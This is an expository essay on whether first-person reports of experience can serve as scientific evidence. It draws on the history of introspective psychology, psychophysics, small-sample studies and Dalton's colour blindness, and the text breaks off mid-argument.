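# Can First-Person Data Count as Evidence in Science?

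## What is the objection to first-person data?

First-person data are data about a person's experience that come from that person, such as a patient's report that her knee burns at night or a volunteer's key press whenever he sees a faint light. Psychologists, doctors and neuroscientists collect such data every day. Philosophers have long disputed whether the data belong in science, because only the person having an experience can observe it directly. According to an old objection, such an observation is one data point that the observer cannot share, and no scientific theory can rest on it.

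Suppose Ruth stares at a red square for half a minute and then looks at a white wall. She sees a bluish-green square there, which drifts when her eyes move and soon fades. Nothing on the wall is green, and a friend looking at the same spot sees only the wall. What would make Ruth's green square count as scientific data?

The square Ruth saw is an experience, a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as hurting or tasting salt. A datum is a piece of information that somebody has collected, so somebody must at least note what Ruth saw and under what conditions. The datum becomes evidence when it changes how reasonable it is to believe a hypothesis. If one psychologist thinks that afterimages keep the colour of the original and another thinks that they take the opposite colour, seeing a green square after a red one favours the second hypothesis.

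Philosophers have given evidence several roles, two of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) discusses together. Evidence justifies a person's beliefs, and it settles disputes between people who hold rival theories. The objection to first-person data concerns the second role. Ruth's experience seems to be an excellent justification for her own belief that she is seeing green, but it seems much less suited to settling the psychologists' dispute, since the one who expected red cannot inspect the square.

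Ruth learns about the square by introspection, that is, by attending to her own current experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions for the process: it yields judgments about a mind and not directly about the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on there now or went on a moment ago. Seeing your scowl in a mirror and concluding that you are angry does not qualify, because you could learn of anyone's anger that way. When Ruth says "green" or points to a patch on a colour chart, she gives a report, meaning any public sign by which a person lets others know what they experience. The subject is the person whom scientists study, and the observer is the person who collects the datum. The objection to first-person data arises because, in introspection, they are the same person.

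### One phrase for three things

Writers who argue about first-person data mean different things by the phrase. In *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2004) distinguishes first-person data about experience (pain, hunger, colour, emotion, passing thoughts) from third-person data about behaviour and brains, and he describes the subjective phenomena themselves as data. In this sense, Ruth's datum is the green square as it looks to her.

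In *Who's On First?*, Daniel Dennett (2003) distinguishes the experience, the subject's belief about it, the verbal judgment that expresses the belief, and the utterance itself. He argues that a science of consciousness should start from utterances and interpret them as far as the beliefs, but no further. Ruth's datum is then her belief that she sees a green square. In *Phenomenal Experiences, First-Person Methods, and the Artificiality of Experimental Data*, the philosopher of science Uljana Feest (2014) treats first-person data as what a researcher gets by asking subjects to report some aspect of their experience. On this account, the datum is something like the word "green" in a laboratory notebook.

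Ruth's experience, her belief about it, and her report of it can differ. She might have a second, fainter afterimage at the edge of her vision and never notice it, so she has an experience but no belief about it. She might have read that red leaves a green afterimage, and so believe hers is greener than it is. Or she might say "blue" by a slip of the tongue, and then her report matches neither her belief nor her experience.

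Philosophers disagree about how much it matters whether "first-person data" means mental states or information about them. In the blog post *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, Gualtiero Piccinini complains that some philosophers slide between the two, and that this is part of what makes first-person data seem private. He holds that scientific data are always information about a thing, never the thing itself. Chalmers replies beneath the post that he primarily means information about experiences, and that scientists in every field also use "data" loosely for whatever they measure. The reply is fair about usage, but the objection to first-person data is much stronger on one meaning than on the other, so readers have to check each time which one is meant.

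### The argument

Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Scientific evidence must be open to more than one observer.
2. An experience is open to only one observer, the person who has it.
3. So an experience is not scientific evidence.
4. So no scientific theory can rest on experiences.

One objection is that first-person data fail the publicity requirement. Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, describes this requirement as a traditional view that only methods different investigators can use, and that lead them to agree, produce scientific evidence. Carl Hempel similarly wanted every statement of empirical science to be testable by evidence that different observers can secure. A second objection is that first-person data are hard to gather because experience is private. Chalmers defends first-person data but still calls privacy the most obvious obstacle to gathering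 them, since no "consciousness meter" exists to show an investigator what someone else sees.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 if "open to" means the same thing in both, which is not obvious. Ruth's friend cannot see the green square, but he can ask her about it, hand her a colour chart, or time how long the square takes to fade. If "open to an observer" means that the observer can perceive the thing directly, line 2 is very plausible. But line 1 is then doubtful, because nobody perceives the core of the sun directly and astronomers still have a good deal of evidence about it. If it means that the observer can find out about the thing in some way, line 1 is plausible but line 2 becomes doubtful. The objector needs a reading on which both lines are true.

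The step to line 4 also has a gap. A theory of afterimages might rest on reports, and reports are not private. Everyone in the room hears Ruth say "green", and a tape recorder can record it. If "report" replaces "experience" in line 2, the line is false.

An objector can accept all this and still ask who could tell whether Ruth's words follow what she sees, since the word "green" is evidence about afterimages only if they do. That is a good question, but it raises the worry that nobody can catch a mistake, which is different from the objection in the numbered lines that nobody else can look.

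### Three complaints

Someone who dismisses an experience as "a single unshareable data point" is making three objections: there is only one case (sample size), only one person can observe it (privacy), and nobody can tell when that person is wrong (the lack of an independent check). A datum can have any one of these problems without the others.

Data can be public even when the sample is a single case. Suppose a lone astronomer sees a flash in the sky that no other telescope catches and that never recurs. Anyone who had pointed a telescope at the same spot could have seen it, and a second telescope could have exposed a speck of dust on the first. This is roughly why Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, counts such sightings as public. A single case is not always weak evidence, either. In linguistics, according to the Association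 for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, one counterexample can do substantial damage to a theory.

Synaesthesia is private but has neither of the other two faults. In one common form of the condition, letters and digits printed in black look coloured. Only the synaesthete sees her colours, but she can sit through two hundred trials, and researchers can recruit other synaesthetes. Her reports can also be checked. If 2s and 5s really look different in colour to her, a triangle of 2s hidden in a field of 5s should stand out as a red triangle does in a green field. Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard tried patterns of this sort in 2001 and, as Chalmers recounts, found the effect in synaesthetes but not in other people. The result is strong evidence against the suspicion that synaesthetes merely associate digits with colours and see nothing unusual, though it does not show which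 shade of red a given synaesthete sees.

Suppose a village clerk wrote down every evening for forty years whether it had rained, and no other record of the district's weather survives. Anybody in the village could have looked at the sky. The only fault in the clerk's more than fourteen thousand entries is that no one today can check them, so no one can pick out the evenings when the clerk was drunk and guessed.

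Many witnesses do not make a method sound if other investigators cannot get the same results with it. Piccinini gives the example of auras. Believers recommend staring for thirty seconds or more at the forehead of a person who stands against a white background, until a coloured halo appears at the edge of vision. Many people claim to have seen one. Most people who follow the instructions would see nothing, so they cannot find out whether auras correlate with anything else. Piccinini calls the aura method private because it gives different investigators different results. An experience is private in another sense, because only one person can have it. Much of the dispute over first-person data comes from switching between these two senses.

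People probably run the complaints together because the most familiar check on an observer is a second observer. If only Ruth can look, it is tempting to conclude that there is no check of any kind. The most famous version of this thought is Ludwig Wittgenstein's. He imagined keeping a diary in which he wrote a sign each time a certain sensation came back. To decide whether today's sensation was the same as last week's, he would have only his impression to go on. In a passage reproduced in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, he concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and that talk of being right is therefore out of place. He was writing about the meaning of the sign, not the standing of scientific data, but the worry is easy to extend to data.

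The synaesthetes show that the conclusion does not follow from privacy alone, since a private experience can have effects that other people can test. It is less clear whether such tests are enough. Feest agrees with Piccinini that the scientific data are public reports, but is not confident that anyone can establish that a report of experience is true, because other people have access to the experience only through the person who has it.

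### Why it matters

If the objection were sound, scientists would have to give up much of what they now think they know. In experiments he began in 1910, for example, the psychologist Max Wertheimer showed people two stimuli in quick succession and varied the interval between them. According to Feest, people saw two lights alternate when the interval was about 200 milliseconds, and saw both flash at once when it was about 30. At 60 or slightly less, they saw a light move across, or saw movement without a moving object, although nothing in the apparatus moved. These results are about what people saw, and Wertheimer relied on their descriptions to get them.

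Much the same is true of illusions in general, of pain, and of dreams. A doctor who wants to know how much something hurts has to ask the patient, and a researcher who wakes a sleeper has little besides the sleeper's account of what the dream was about. Even to show that someone has perceived a word unconsciously, Chalmers notes, experimenters usually need the person's report that they experienced nothing. Goldman concludes that the practice of cognitive scientists is in tension with the publicity requirement and that one of them should give way. He would drop the requirement.

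There are three questions to answer. Is what Ruth sees on the wall evidence about what other people would see? Does it matter to science that only she can observe it? If she is mistaken about her green square, could anyone, including Ruth, discover the mistake?

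## Why has science asked for public evidence?

The objection to first-person data starts from the premise that scientific evidence must be open to more than one observer. People who accept this premise usually have in mind cases in which one person made a mistaken observation and someone else discovered the error.

In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook for recording stars as crossing a wire in the telescope most of a second later than Maskelyne did. More than twenty years later the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel compared experienced observers and found that their times also differed, by fairly steady amounts. Astronomers called this difference the personal equation and learned to correct for it. If Kinnebrook had worked alone, he would have had no reason to think his times were late.

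Expectation can mislead a whole laboratory. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which he and his colleagues detected by judging whether a faint light had brightened. The American physicist Robert Wood visited them and secretly removed the prism that they thought was bending the rays, but they went on reporting the same measurements. Science also needs second observers to catch fraud. In 1926 the zoologist G. K. Noble examined a toad that Paul Kammerer had exhibited as proof that animals inherit acquired traits, and found that the dark colour on its forelimb, the supposed evidence, was ink. Maskelyne could observe the star himself, Wood could handle the apparatus, and Noble could examine the toad.

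### Popper's Crusoe

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, Karl Popper held that a scientific statement is objective if different people can test it. He thought that an experience cannot justify a theory, and that one person's certainty about an observation, however strong, gives nobody else a reason to accept it. But he allowed theories about experiences. A psychologist can hypothesize that someone feels certain, predict how that person will behave as a result, and then watch what they do.

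In chapter 23 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories and an observatory on his island and writes papers whose results happen to match our own. Popper thought Crusoe's science was incomplete because nobody else can check his results or correct the prejudices that come from his particular history, and he never has to explain his work to someone who has not done it. Popper's example is the personal equation, the error that an observer's reaction time introduces into measurements. Crusoe might conceivably notice changes in his own reaction time, but real astronomers discovered the personal equation because their results clashed.

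The story gives the objector less than he needs. Crusoe lacks colleagues, but any visitor who lands on the island can look at his stars. Ruth, with her green afterimage, has plenty of colleagues. They can criticise her procedure, try it on themselves and make her explain what she means by "green", though they cannot look at her square. Popper's complaint fits a psychologist who trusts his own introspection and consults nobody. It does not obviously fit a laboratory that collects reports from a hundred people. (Chalmers has a Crusoe of his own, whom he uses to defend first-person data.)

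The logical empiricist philosophers Carl Hempel and Herbert Feigl turned the idea into a rule. In *Fundamentals of Concept Formation in Empirical Science* (1952), Hempel demanded evidence that more than one observer can secure and that does not essentially depend on who the observer is. In "The Scientific Outlook" (1953), Feigl asked that anyone with enough intelligence and the right equipment could in principle test a scientific claim, at least indirectly and to some degree. He wanted to keep out truths that only mystics and visionaries can reach.

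Feigl's word "indirectly" is important because a claim about Ruth's afterimage may qualify if indirect tests are enough. Hempel's wording sounds stricter, but it also leaves open whether the evidence is the square Ruth sees or her report of it.

Hempel and Feigl wrote after decades of trouble in psychology, which Popper knew at first hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he earned his doctorate in 1928 with a dissertation on method in the psychology of thinking. His supervisor was Karl Bühler, who had taken part in the best-known dispute in the history of introspection twenty years earlier.

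### Can a mind watch itself?

Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, thought introspection fails whether or not a second observer can check it. Spener, in *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*, finds a practical and a conceptual argument in his work. The practical argument is that attending to an experience changes it. If you are looking at a horse and turn your attention to your seeing, you no longer attend to the horse as you did. The conceptual argument is that introspection would require a single self to split in two, with one part attending while the other watched, which Comte thought made no sense.

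John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that people can attend to several things at once, as many as six according to William Hamilton's experiments. In any case, he added, a psychologist can wait a moment and describe the experience from fresh memory. William James agreed in 1890 that psychologists have to describe experiences from memory. He thought that a man who says "I feel tired" is already in a different state from the tiredness of a moment before. Such descriptions often go wrong, as all observations do, and the only safeguard James saw was for later views to correct earlier ones until observers reached a consensus.

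Comte's practical argument applies well to some experiences and poorly to others. Anger cools when the angry person studies it, as Franz Brentano pointed out, but Ruth's green square mostly persists when she attends to it. The argument also has nothing to do with privacy, since if it held for every experience, even Ruth would have no datum to use.

Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first formal psychology laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, took Comte's worry seriously. He distinguished self-observation, in which a person deliberately watches his own experience, from inner perception, the passing awareness people ordinarily have of their experiences. He thought self-observation distorts the experience being watched, and he compared psychologists who relied on it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a bog by his own hair. He trusted inner perception, but nobody can use it deliberately, because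 trying to do so turns it into self-observation. So Wundt used apparatus to produce a simple experience repeatedly, at known moments, and asked only for a simple judgment or response. Thoughts and emotions follow stimuli less dependably, so he left them to other methods, including the study of language, myth and custom.

Wundt's observers had long training and knew what each experiment was for. Eric Schwitzgebel reports in *Titchener's Introspective Training Manual* that Wundt had a reputation for refusing data from anyone who had done fewer than 10,000 introspections in the laboratory.

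### Titchener's students

Edward Titchener, an Englishman who studied under Wundt and then ran the laboratory at Cornell, wanted much more from his observers. He hoped to analyse experience into its simplest sensory parts, so he needed descriptions. He thought quantitative introspection was harder than equally precise work in chemistry, and that a beginner's reports were useless for demanding experiments. His laboratory manual (1901–1905) runs to 1,600 pages, with separate parts for student and instructor.

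One of its exercises uses two whistles of about 1,584 and 1,980 vibrations a second. The ear adds a faint third tone, which beginners often miss, at the difference between the two frequencies (396, two octaves below the lower whistle). The student sounds the pair until he is sure he hears the extra tone. He then moves on to other intervals and to softer and shorter sounds, and picks the closest match to the tone he hears from several comparison tones. The instructor can calculate the correct pitch from the two frequencies, so he can tell the student when he is wrong.

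Another exercise concerns afterimages like Ruth's. The student sits in the dark for five minutes. His partner then pulls back a curtain, and the student stares for twenty seconds at the bar between two window panes, closes his eyes and describes what he sees over the next few minutes. Titchener wrote that the first reports were chaos but that practised observers came to agree. After a brief image in the original colour, they saw blue, then green fading almost to white, then deep red, then deep blue, and sometimes dark green at the end. Some also saw yellow just before the deep red. The student had to repeat the exercise until his reports matched from trial to trial, and the instructor's volume set out the expected sequence.

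Other psychologists reported different sequences. Paul Homuth, who in 1913 insisted on months of practice, saw mainly blue alternating with violets and magenta, and a brownish yellow at the end. William Berry reviewed the literature back to Aristotle in 1922 and concluded that there was no fixed order. Two researchers in 1937 found a consistent order similar to Titchener's. Schwitzgebel tried the window himself in 2009, saw lavender and then a brilliant red, and cannot believe that he missed a green. Psychologists eventually dropped the matter without settling it. An instructor could show a student that he had misheard the third tone, but he could check a report of the colours only against other people's reports.

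### Thought without images

Oswald Külpe, another of Wundt's students, built up a laboratory at Würzburg whose members ignored Wundt's limits and studied thinking. In 1901 Karl Marbe had people lift two weights, judge which was heavier and then say what had passed through their minds as they judged. They could find nothing in particular that made the experience a judgment. Bühler read out questions and aphorisms that took some thought. His observers, Külpe among them, answered yes or no and then described what they had experienced before answering. They reported knowing something, doubting it or suddenly seeing the point, without any mental picture or bodily sensation.

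Titchener denied that the imageless thought reported at Würzburg existed. He held that all experience consists of sensory elements, and that the Würzburg observers had either mistaken a faint compound of sensations for something new or let their theories influence their reports. In lectures published in 1909, he said that even the idea of meaning came to him as a picture, the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into some dark plastic material. Wundt argued in 1907 that Bühler's sessions at Würzburg were not proper experiments, because the observer could not prepare for the question and could not repeat the experience, since he would already know the answer the second time.

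Suppose a Würzburg observer says he understood a proverb without any imagery. Titchener can answer that he overlooked a faint image. Albert Michotte, a Belgian psychologist who had used the Würzburg method himself, came to think this reply was fair, because failing to notice an image does not prove there was none. If a Cornell observer reports a slight tension in the throat as he grasps the proverb, a Würzburger can answer that Cornell taught him to look for such sensations, or that looking for them produced them. No instrument of the time could detect what was in dispute, so each side could offer only more reports, which the other could explain away. It is also possible that both sides described their own thinking correctly and that people think in different ways.

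Titchener expected more methodical observation either to resolve the disagreement between Würzburg and Cornell or to explain it. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) imagines that psychologists have standardised their observers' training, practice and passing moods. But someone would have to choose which training to make standard, and psychologists at Würzburg had no reason to accept Cornell's.

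### Watson's case

In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It*, John B. Watson (1913), an American who had spent nearly twelve years experimenting on animals, argued that psychologists should give up introspection. He wrote that when an introspective result could not be reproduced, psychologists blamed the observer, whereas chemists would suspect their apparatus or the purity of their chemicals. An observer who failed to find the right number of grades of clearness in attention was said to introspect poorly, and one who found a feeling clear was said to be seeing too much. Watson predicted that unless psychologists abandoned the method, they would still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have extension.

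Despite his slogans, Watson still used people's reports, though he stopped treating them as descriptions of an inner state. He would ask a person to adjust one light until it matched another, or to say whether a stimulus was present. He called this the language method and regarded it as a faster way to get results he could also get with rewards and punishments. He used punishment to check answers he distrusted. If a man with a suspected defect of vision said that two lights were the same red, Watson would punish him for responding to the wrong one and see whether he could learn to tell them apart.

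Watson also introspected, explaining in a footnote that he had once believed in clear mental images but that closer examination had led him to deny having any. Margaret Washburn, Titchener's first doctoral student, answered that some minds may be poorly furnished, but that their owners should not treat their own limitations as a universal law. *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology* (Costall, 2006) recounts the exchange.

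### The textbook story

Many textbooks tell the history of psychology in three stages. In this account, psychology began with Wundt as the study of the mind by introspection. Watson then rejected introspection because it was unreliable, and cognitive psychologists later returned to studying the mind without returning to introspection. Much of this account goes back to Edwin Boring, a student of Titchener's who became American psychology's semi-official historian. Costall argues that Boring passed on Titchener's version of Wundt as established fact, although Boring remarked that when Titchener wrote about Wundt he seemed to be writing about himself.

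The historian Kurt Danziger reviewed the research from Wundt's laboratory and found mostly time measurements and simple judgments about stimuli. Researchers there rarely used introspection in any fuller sense, and when they did, it was mainly to explain differences between individuals or to check that an experimental manipulation had worked. Long descriptive reports were a speciality of psychologists at Cornell and Würzburg in the early twentieth century, and Wundt was among the harshest critics of such reports. Watson's 1913 article does not mention Wundt. When Watson called for psychology to abandon introspection, American psychologists had already been measuring reaction times and memory for years.

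Schwitzgebel stays closer to the traditional account. He grants that early psychologists did other kinds of work, but he puts introspection at the centre of their programme and points out that Wundt named inner perception as psychology's method. The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. The Leipzig laboratory relied on it if judging one tone louder than another counts, but hardly used it if only describing what an experience is like does. Wundt himself dismissed the demand for a method that excluded self-observation altogether as nonsense.

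Historians also doubt that the Würzburg psychologists lost the argument. According to *Introspection and the Würzburg School*, the group disappeared soon after its leading members died or separated, and these accidents did more to end its work than any proof that introspection is flawed. In Germany, the Gestalt psychologists, who had their own disagreements with Wundt and Titchener, took over much of the field. Titchener's programme faded around the time of his death in 1927.

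### Why did it fail?

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, gives strong reason to doubt the usual view that the introspectionists failed because their data were private. Psychophysicists relied on reports before Wundt had a laboratory and have done so ever since.

Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference in weight a person can notice is roughly a constant fraction of the weight he starts from. If he can just tell 410 grams from 400, he needs about 820 to notice a difference from 800. In symbols, ΔI / I = k, where I is the weight, ΔI the smallest noticeable addition and k the fraction, here one fortieth. Gustav Fechner then assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. Starting from a weight I₀, n steps lead to I = I₀(1 + k)ⁿ, so

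n = log(I / I₀) / log(1 + k).

Felt heaviness therefore grows with the logarithm of the weight. Doubling a weight takes about 28 steps, whether it starts at 100 grams or a kilogram.

To find k, the experimenter must rely on the subject saying "heavier" or "the same", and only the subject feels the weights. But the experimenter knows which weight is heavier, so she can present the same one twice, or change the order, to catch a subject who guesses or favours the right hand. Jack and Roepstorff (2003), in *Why Trust the Subject?*, name psychophysics, memory and problem solving as fields in which experiments show that carefully collected reports are reliable. Experimenters cannot check Fechner's further assumption, that all the steps feel equally large, in this way, and psychologists have argued about his law on and off ever since.

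The feeling of a weight is as private as a thought, so privacy alone cannot explain why one kind of report worked and the other did not. A behaviourist will reply that weight judgments measure a person's ability to tell weights apart and reveal nothing about feelings. That account is reasonable for weights but harder to apply to Ruth, because there is nothing green on the wall for her to detect. The behaviourist has to treat her word "green" as a response to the state of her own eyes and brain, which makes it informative about something happening only in her.

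Some of the questions were surely too fine, such as how many grades of clearness attention has, but that doesn't explain all the disagreements. Students learned to hear the faint third tone produced when two whistles sound together, which is a fine distinction. Yet the laboratories never agreed on something as coarse as the colour of an afterimage that lasts several seconds. Whether people can think without images isn't a fine question either, but it is vague, because the two sides never settled how faint a sensation could be and still count.

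The observers' training explains more. Observers within each school largely agreed while the schools disagreed with each other, as one would expect if students were learning their teacher's theory along with his method. Spener, following Danziger, notes that theoretical differences began to show up in the introspective data, not just in how psychologists interpreted them. Titchener argued that nobody looks at his own mind without preconceptions and that a trained observer is better than a novice at setting them aside. He may have been right, but as Schwitzgebel points out, nobody ever tested the training adequately. It seems clear that practice with the whistles could make a student more accurate, because there was a right answer to correct him by. When the only standard was the sequence in the instructor's volume, practice could make students agree without making them more accurate.

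Piccinini (2002), in *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods*, defends the publicity requirement as a protection against this sort of deadlock, in which investigators using non-public methods give different answers to the same question. Cornell and Würzburg fit this description well. But as Goldman states it, the requirement is only that different investigators can use a method and that it leads them to agree. If every psychologist in 1910 had trained at Cornell, they might all have agreed that thought consists of images and sensations, and Titchener's method would then have met the requirement.

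## Is one person's experience a sample of one?

Of the three complaints about the "single unshareable data point", the one about sample size has the least to do with experience, because it applies equally to the flash in the sky that only one astronomer saw. How serious that complaint is depends on how much scientists can learn from very few cases, and psychologists have learned a good deal from them.

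Between 1879 and 1884 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied forgetting with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, waited between twenty minutes and a month, and then measured how much time he saved when relearning them. He saved about 58 per cent after twenty minutes, 44 per cent after an hour, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the experiment in 2015, with Dros as the only subject, and got a very similar curve. Dros spent 70 hours on it.

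Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend small samples in psychology by citing Ebbinghaus and Gustav Fechner, who tested his law of sensation mostly on himself. Both men knew exactly what they were testing, which should have made their results less reliable, but textbooks still print them. Smith and Little concede that these are the cases that lasted, while other studies of one person did not. The examples therefore show only that one subject can be enough.

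Ebbinghaus measured how long he took to learn a list, which someone else with a watch could also have measured. Max Wertheimer's experiments on apparent movement are closer to the case of Ruth's afterimage, because his results were entirely about how things looked.

### Three observers

Wertheimer ran his main experiments in Frankfurt in the autumn and winter of 1910 and published them in 1912. He used a tachistoscope, a device that shows a picture for a brief, controlled time. A spinning wheel let the observer see a white strip on a dark ground through one slit and then another strip through a second slit. The speed of the wheel set the interval between the two strips.

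When the interval between the strips was about 200 milliseconds, observers saw one strip and then the other. At about 60 they saw a single strip move, and at about 30 they saw both strips at once. The Center for the History of Psychology's *Max Wertheimer Tachistoscope* gives 180 and 56 for the two longer intervals, so the figures are approximate. At the middle interval, observers could not distinguish what they saw from real movement. At slightly shorter intervals, after many viewings, they saw movement without an object.

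Wertheimer's study of apparent movement had only three participants, according to Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012) in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*. He thought three were enough because the effects appeared "in every case unequivocally, spontaneously, and compellingly". He was right about the moving strip, but later researchers found it hard to demonstrate movement without an object convincingly using two strips. This was partly because Wertheimer did not say precisely which settings produced the effect, an omission that more participants would not have fixed.

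More observers would also not have removed a worry that Feest raises about experiments of this kind. Wertheimer treated his subjects' descriptions of what they saw as final, leaving no room for error. But experimenters get people to agree partly through their choice of stimuli and the wording of their instructions, and they may choose both to suit what they expect to find. If the instructions shape the answers, a hundred people who follow them will agree as closely as three.

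### More trials or more people?

According to Smith and Little, vision researchers often publish studies of two or three observers, many of whom work in the laboratory. Each observer does a very large number of trials. Smith and Little regard each observer as a complete experiment, so a study of three people who give the same result contains its own replications.

They contrast this with a project in which researchers repeated 100 published studies, mostly from social and cognitive psychology, and failed to reproduce about two thirds of them. They argue that vision science has no comparable crisis. This is their judgment of the field rather than a count of failed replications, but they give reasons for it. Vision researchers measure quantities such as duration and contrast on exact scales, test theories that predict whole curves, and reduce the differences between observers before the experiment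 starts.

Averaging over a group can also hide what happens in each person. Suppose every member learns a task suddenly, but at different moments. The group's average score will rise smoothly, and a psychologist who looks only at the average may wrongly conclude that each person learned gradually.

Why many trials on one person are not a substitute for many people is easiest to see from a formula. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average, over all people, of the interval at which apparent movement looks best. She tests m people with n judgments each. Let b be the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the best interval from person to person, and w the standard deviation of one person's judgments from trial to trial. The typical error of her estimate is

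√(b²/m + w²/(mn)).

Suppose w, the spread of one person's judgments, is 10 milliseconds and b, the spread between people, is 2. If one person makes 400 judgments, the researcher knows that person's best interval to within about half a millisecond, since 10/√400 = 0.5. If the researcher uses that figure to estimate the average for everyone, the typical error is about 2.1 milliseconds, and a million more judgments from the same person would not bring it below 2. If ten people make 40 judgments each, the error falls to 0.8. But if people hardly differ, so that b is 0.2, one person with 400 judgments gives an error of 0.54 and ten people with 40 each give 0.50, so testing ten people barely improves the estimate.

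Many trials with Ruth can therefore establish a fact about her, which applies to everyone else to the extent that people are alike in the relevant respect. But nobody can estimate b from Ruth alone. The researcher needs either data from other people or a reason to think the feature depends on something people share.

Vision researchers deliberately make b smaller. They use practised observers, because people differ most when they are new to a task, and they adjust the stimulus to each observer, for instance by setting its contrast at a fixed multiple of the faintest contrast that observer can detect. But people who have trained together may resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else, as the dispute between Cornell and Würzburg suggests.

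Sometimes there is a definite reason to expect b to be large. Smith and Little describe a study by Helen Ross, who asked whether people from the countryside are more susceptible than city dwellers to illusions that involve horizontal lines. The idea was that the visual system adjusts to the lines a person sees most often, and her results supported it. For a feature like that, three city dwellers are a poor sample no matter how long each is tested.

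One person is enough to refute a claim about everyone. Wertheimer mentions a patient of the neurologist Otto Pötzl who had damage to the back of the brain on both sides. When somebody moved a bright light towards her, she seemed to see several separate lights and no continuous movement. Her case shows that not everybody sees movement, and it gave Wertheimer a reason to think that seeing movement depends on the brain as well as the eye.

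### Dalton's geranium

John Dalton, a schoolteacher who later became famous for his atomic theory, gave the first systematic account of colour blindness, using himself as the main subject, in *Extraordinary Facts relating to the Vision of Colours*, which he read in Manchester on 31 October 1794. He had always thought that people gave some colours foolish names. When he took up botany and seriously asked whether a flower was blue or pink, people assumed he was joking.

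In the autumn of 1792, Dalton happened to look at a pink geranium by candlelight. The flower looked sky-blue to him by day, but now it had no blue in it and was what he called red. Franklin, in *John Dalton's eyes*, reports that other people saw no such change, but that Dalton's brother saw it as he did. Dalton then used a prism to throw the colours of sunlight on a wall in a dark room. Most people distinguished six colours, but he saw two or at most three. Housecroft and Constable (2025), in *Visions of Dalton*, quote him as calling these yellow and blue, or yellow, blue and purple.

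Dalton had been looking at colours for 26 years before the geranium without discovering that his vision was unusual. He had an enormous number of trials but only one subject. He found out by comparing what he saw with what other people saw, and his brother's agreement with him suggested that the peculiarity ran in families. A letter printed in 1777 had already described a shoemaker named Harris who could not distinguish colours. Two of his brothers had the same trouble, but his parents and other siblings did not.

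Dalton thought he was colour-blind because his vitreous humour, the jelly that fills the eye, was blue and filtered out red light. He asked for someone to examine his eyes after his death, and his doctor, Joseph Ransome, did so the day after Dalton died in 1844. The fluids of one eye were perfectly clear. Ransome cut the back off the other eye and looked through it, and scarlet and green objects looked their usual colours.

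The physicist Thomas Young had suggested instead that Dalton lacked the retinal fibres that respond to red. Dalton had written that the part of the spectrum others called red seemed to him "little more than a shade or defect of light", which is what one would expect if he could hardly detect red light. As late as 1968, W. D. Wright, a professor of applied optics, concluded that Dalton's descriptions clearly supported Young's explanation.

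In 1995 David Hunt, John Mollon and their colleagues tested the idea on the remains of Dalton's eyes, which a Manchester society had kept. Hunt told BioWorld that he removed a few slivers about a millimetre long. The team extracted DNA from them and used the polymerase chain reaction, which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to study. They tried one set of primers for the gene for the red-sensitive pigment and another for the gene for the green-sensitive one. Only the red set produced a copy, so Dalton had the red-sensitive pigment but lacked the green-sensitive one.

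The team then reread his descriptions. To someone without the green pigment, the yellow, orange and red parts of the spectrum all have the same hue, and the red part is the dimmest, so it can easily look like a shadow beside the others. According to Franklin, John Herschel and David Brewster, two scientists who had questioned Dalton in person, had found that he did not see the spectrum end early, as a man without the red pigment would. Dalton's account was accurate, but it fitted two diagnoses, and commentators had picked the wrong one. He was mistaken about the cause, which he could not have discovered by attending more closely to how colours looked to him.

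Inherited colour blindness comes in a few kinds, each with its own cause in the genes for the pigments. Dalton lacked the green pigment altogether, as roughly one man in eighty does, and his description of the spectrum is a fair guide to what those men will say about it. It doesn't generalise to people at large, since only about 8 per cent of men of European descent have any red-green deficiency. Once researchers know which kind a case belongs to and what causes that kind, they can learn about many people from one.

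### From my case to everyone's

For most of the things people report, such as afterimages, colours and pains, researchers can collect more cases by asking more people. This seems not to help with one generalisation, that other people have experiences at all. If Ruth wonders whether they do, asking them is no use, because she wants to know whether any experience accompanies their answers.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic reply in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). In my own case, he said, I know of a sequence with three links: something happens to my body, I have a feeling, and I behave in a certain way. In other people I observe the first and last links. Because their bodies and behaviour are like mine, I infer that the middle link is there too. When Ruth's friend burns his hand and snatches it away, she concludes that he felt what she would have felt.

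In section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked, "And how can I generalize the one case so irresponsibly?" He was attacking the idea that people learn what "pain" means only from their own pain. He imagined that everyone has a box whose contents they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might hold different things, or some might be empty. Other philosophers have used his question to criticize Mill's inference, which seems to rest on a sample of one.

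Ruth's thousands of burns, cuts and bruises, each followed by pain, are trials on one subject. Mill's defenders sometimes answer that they give her thousands of cases, but the formula with m and n shows why this reply fails. She can be certain from these trials that burns hurt her, but she can't learn from them how much people differ.

But a sample of one has some value, and that value can be calculated. To illustrate with invented numbers, let F be the feature of seeing green after staring at red. Ruth, who has never tried it, gives half her credence (her degree of confidence) to the hypothesis that everyone has F. She gives the other half to the hypothesis that the share of people with F could be anything from 0 to 1, with all shares equally likely.

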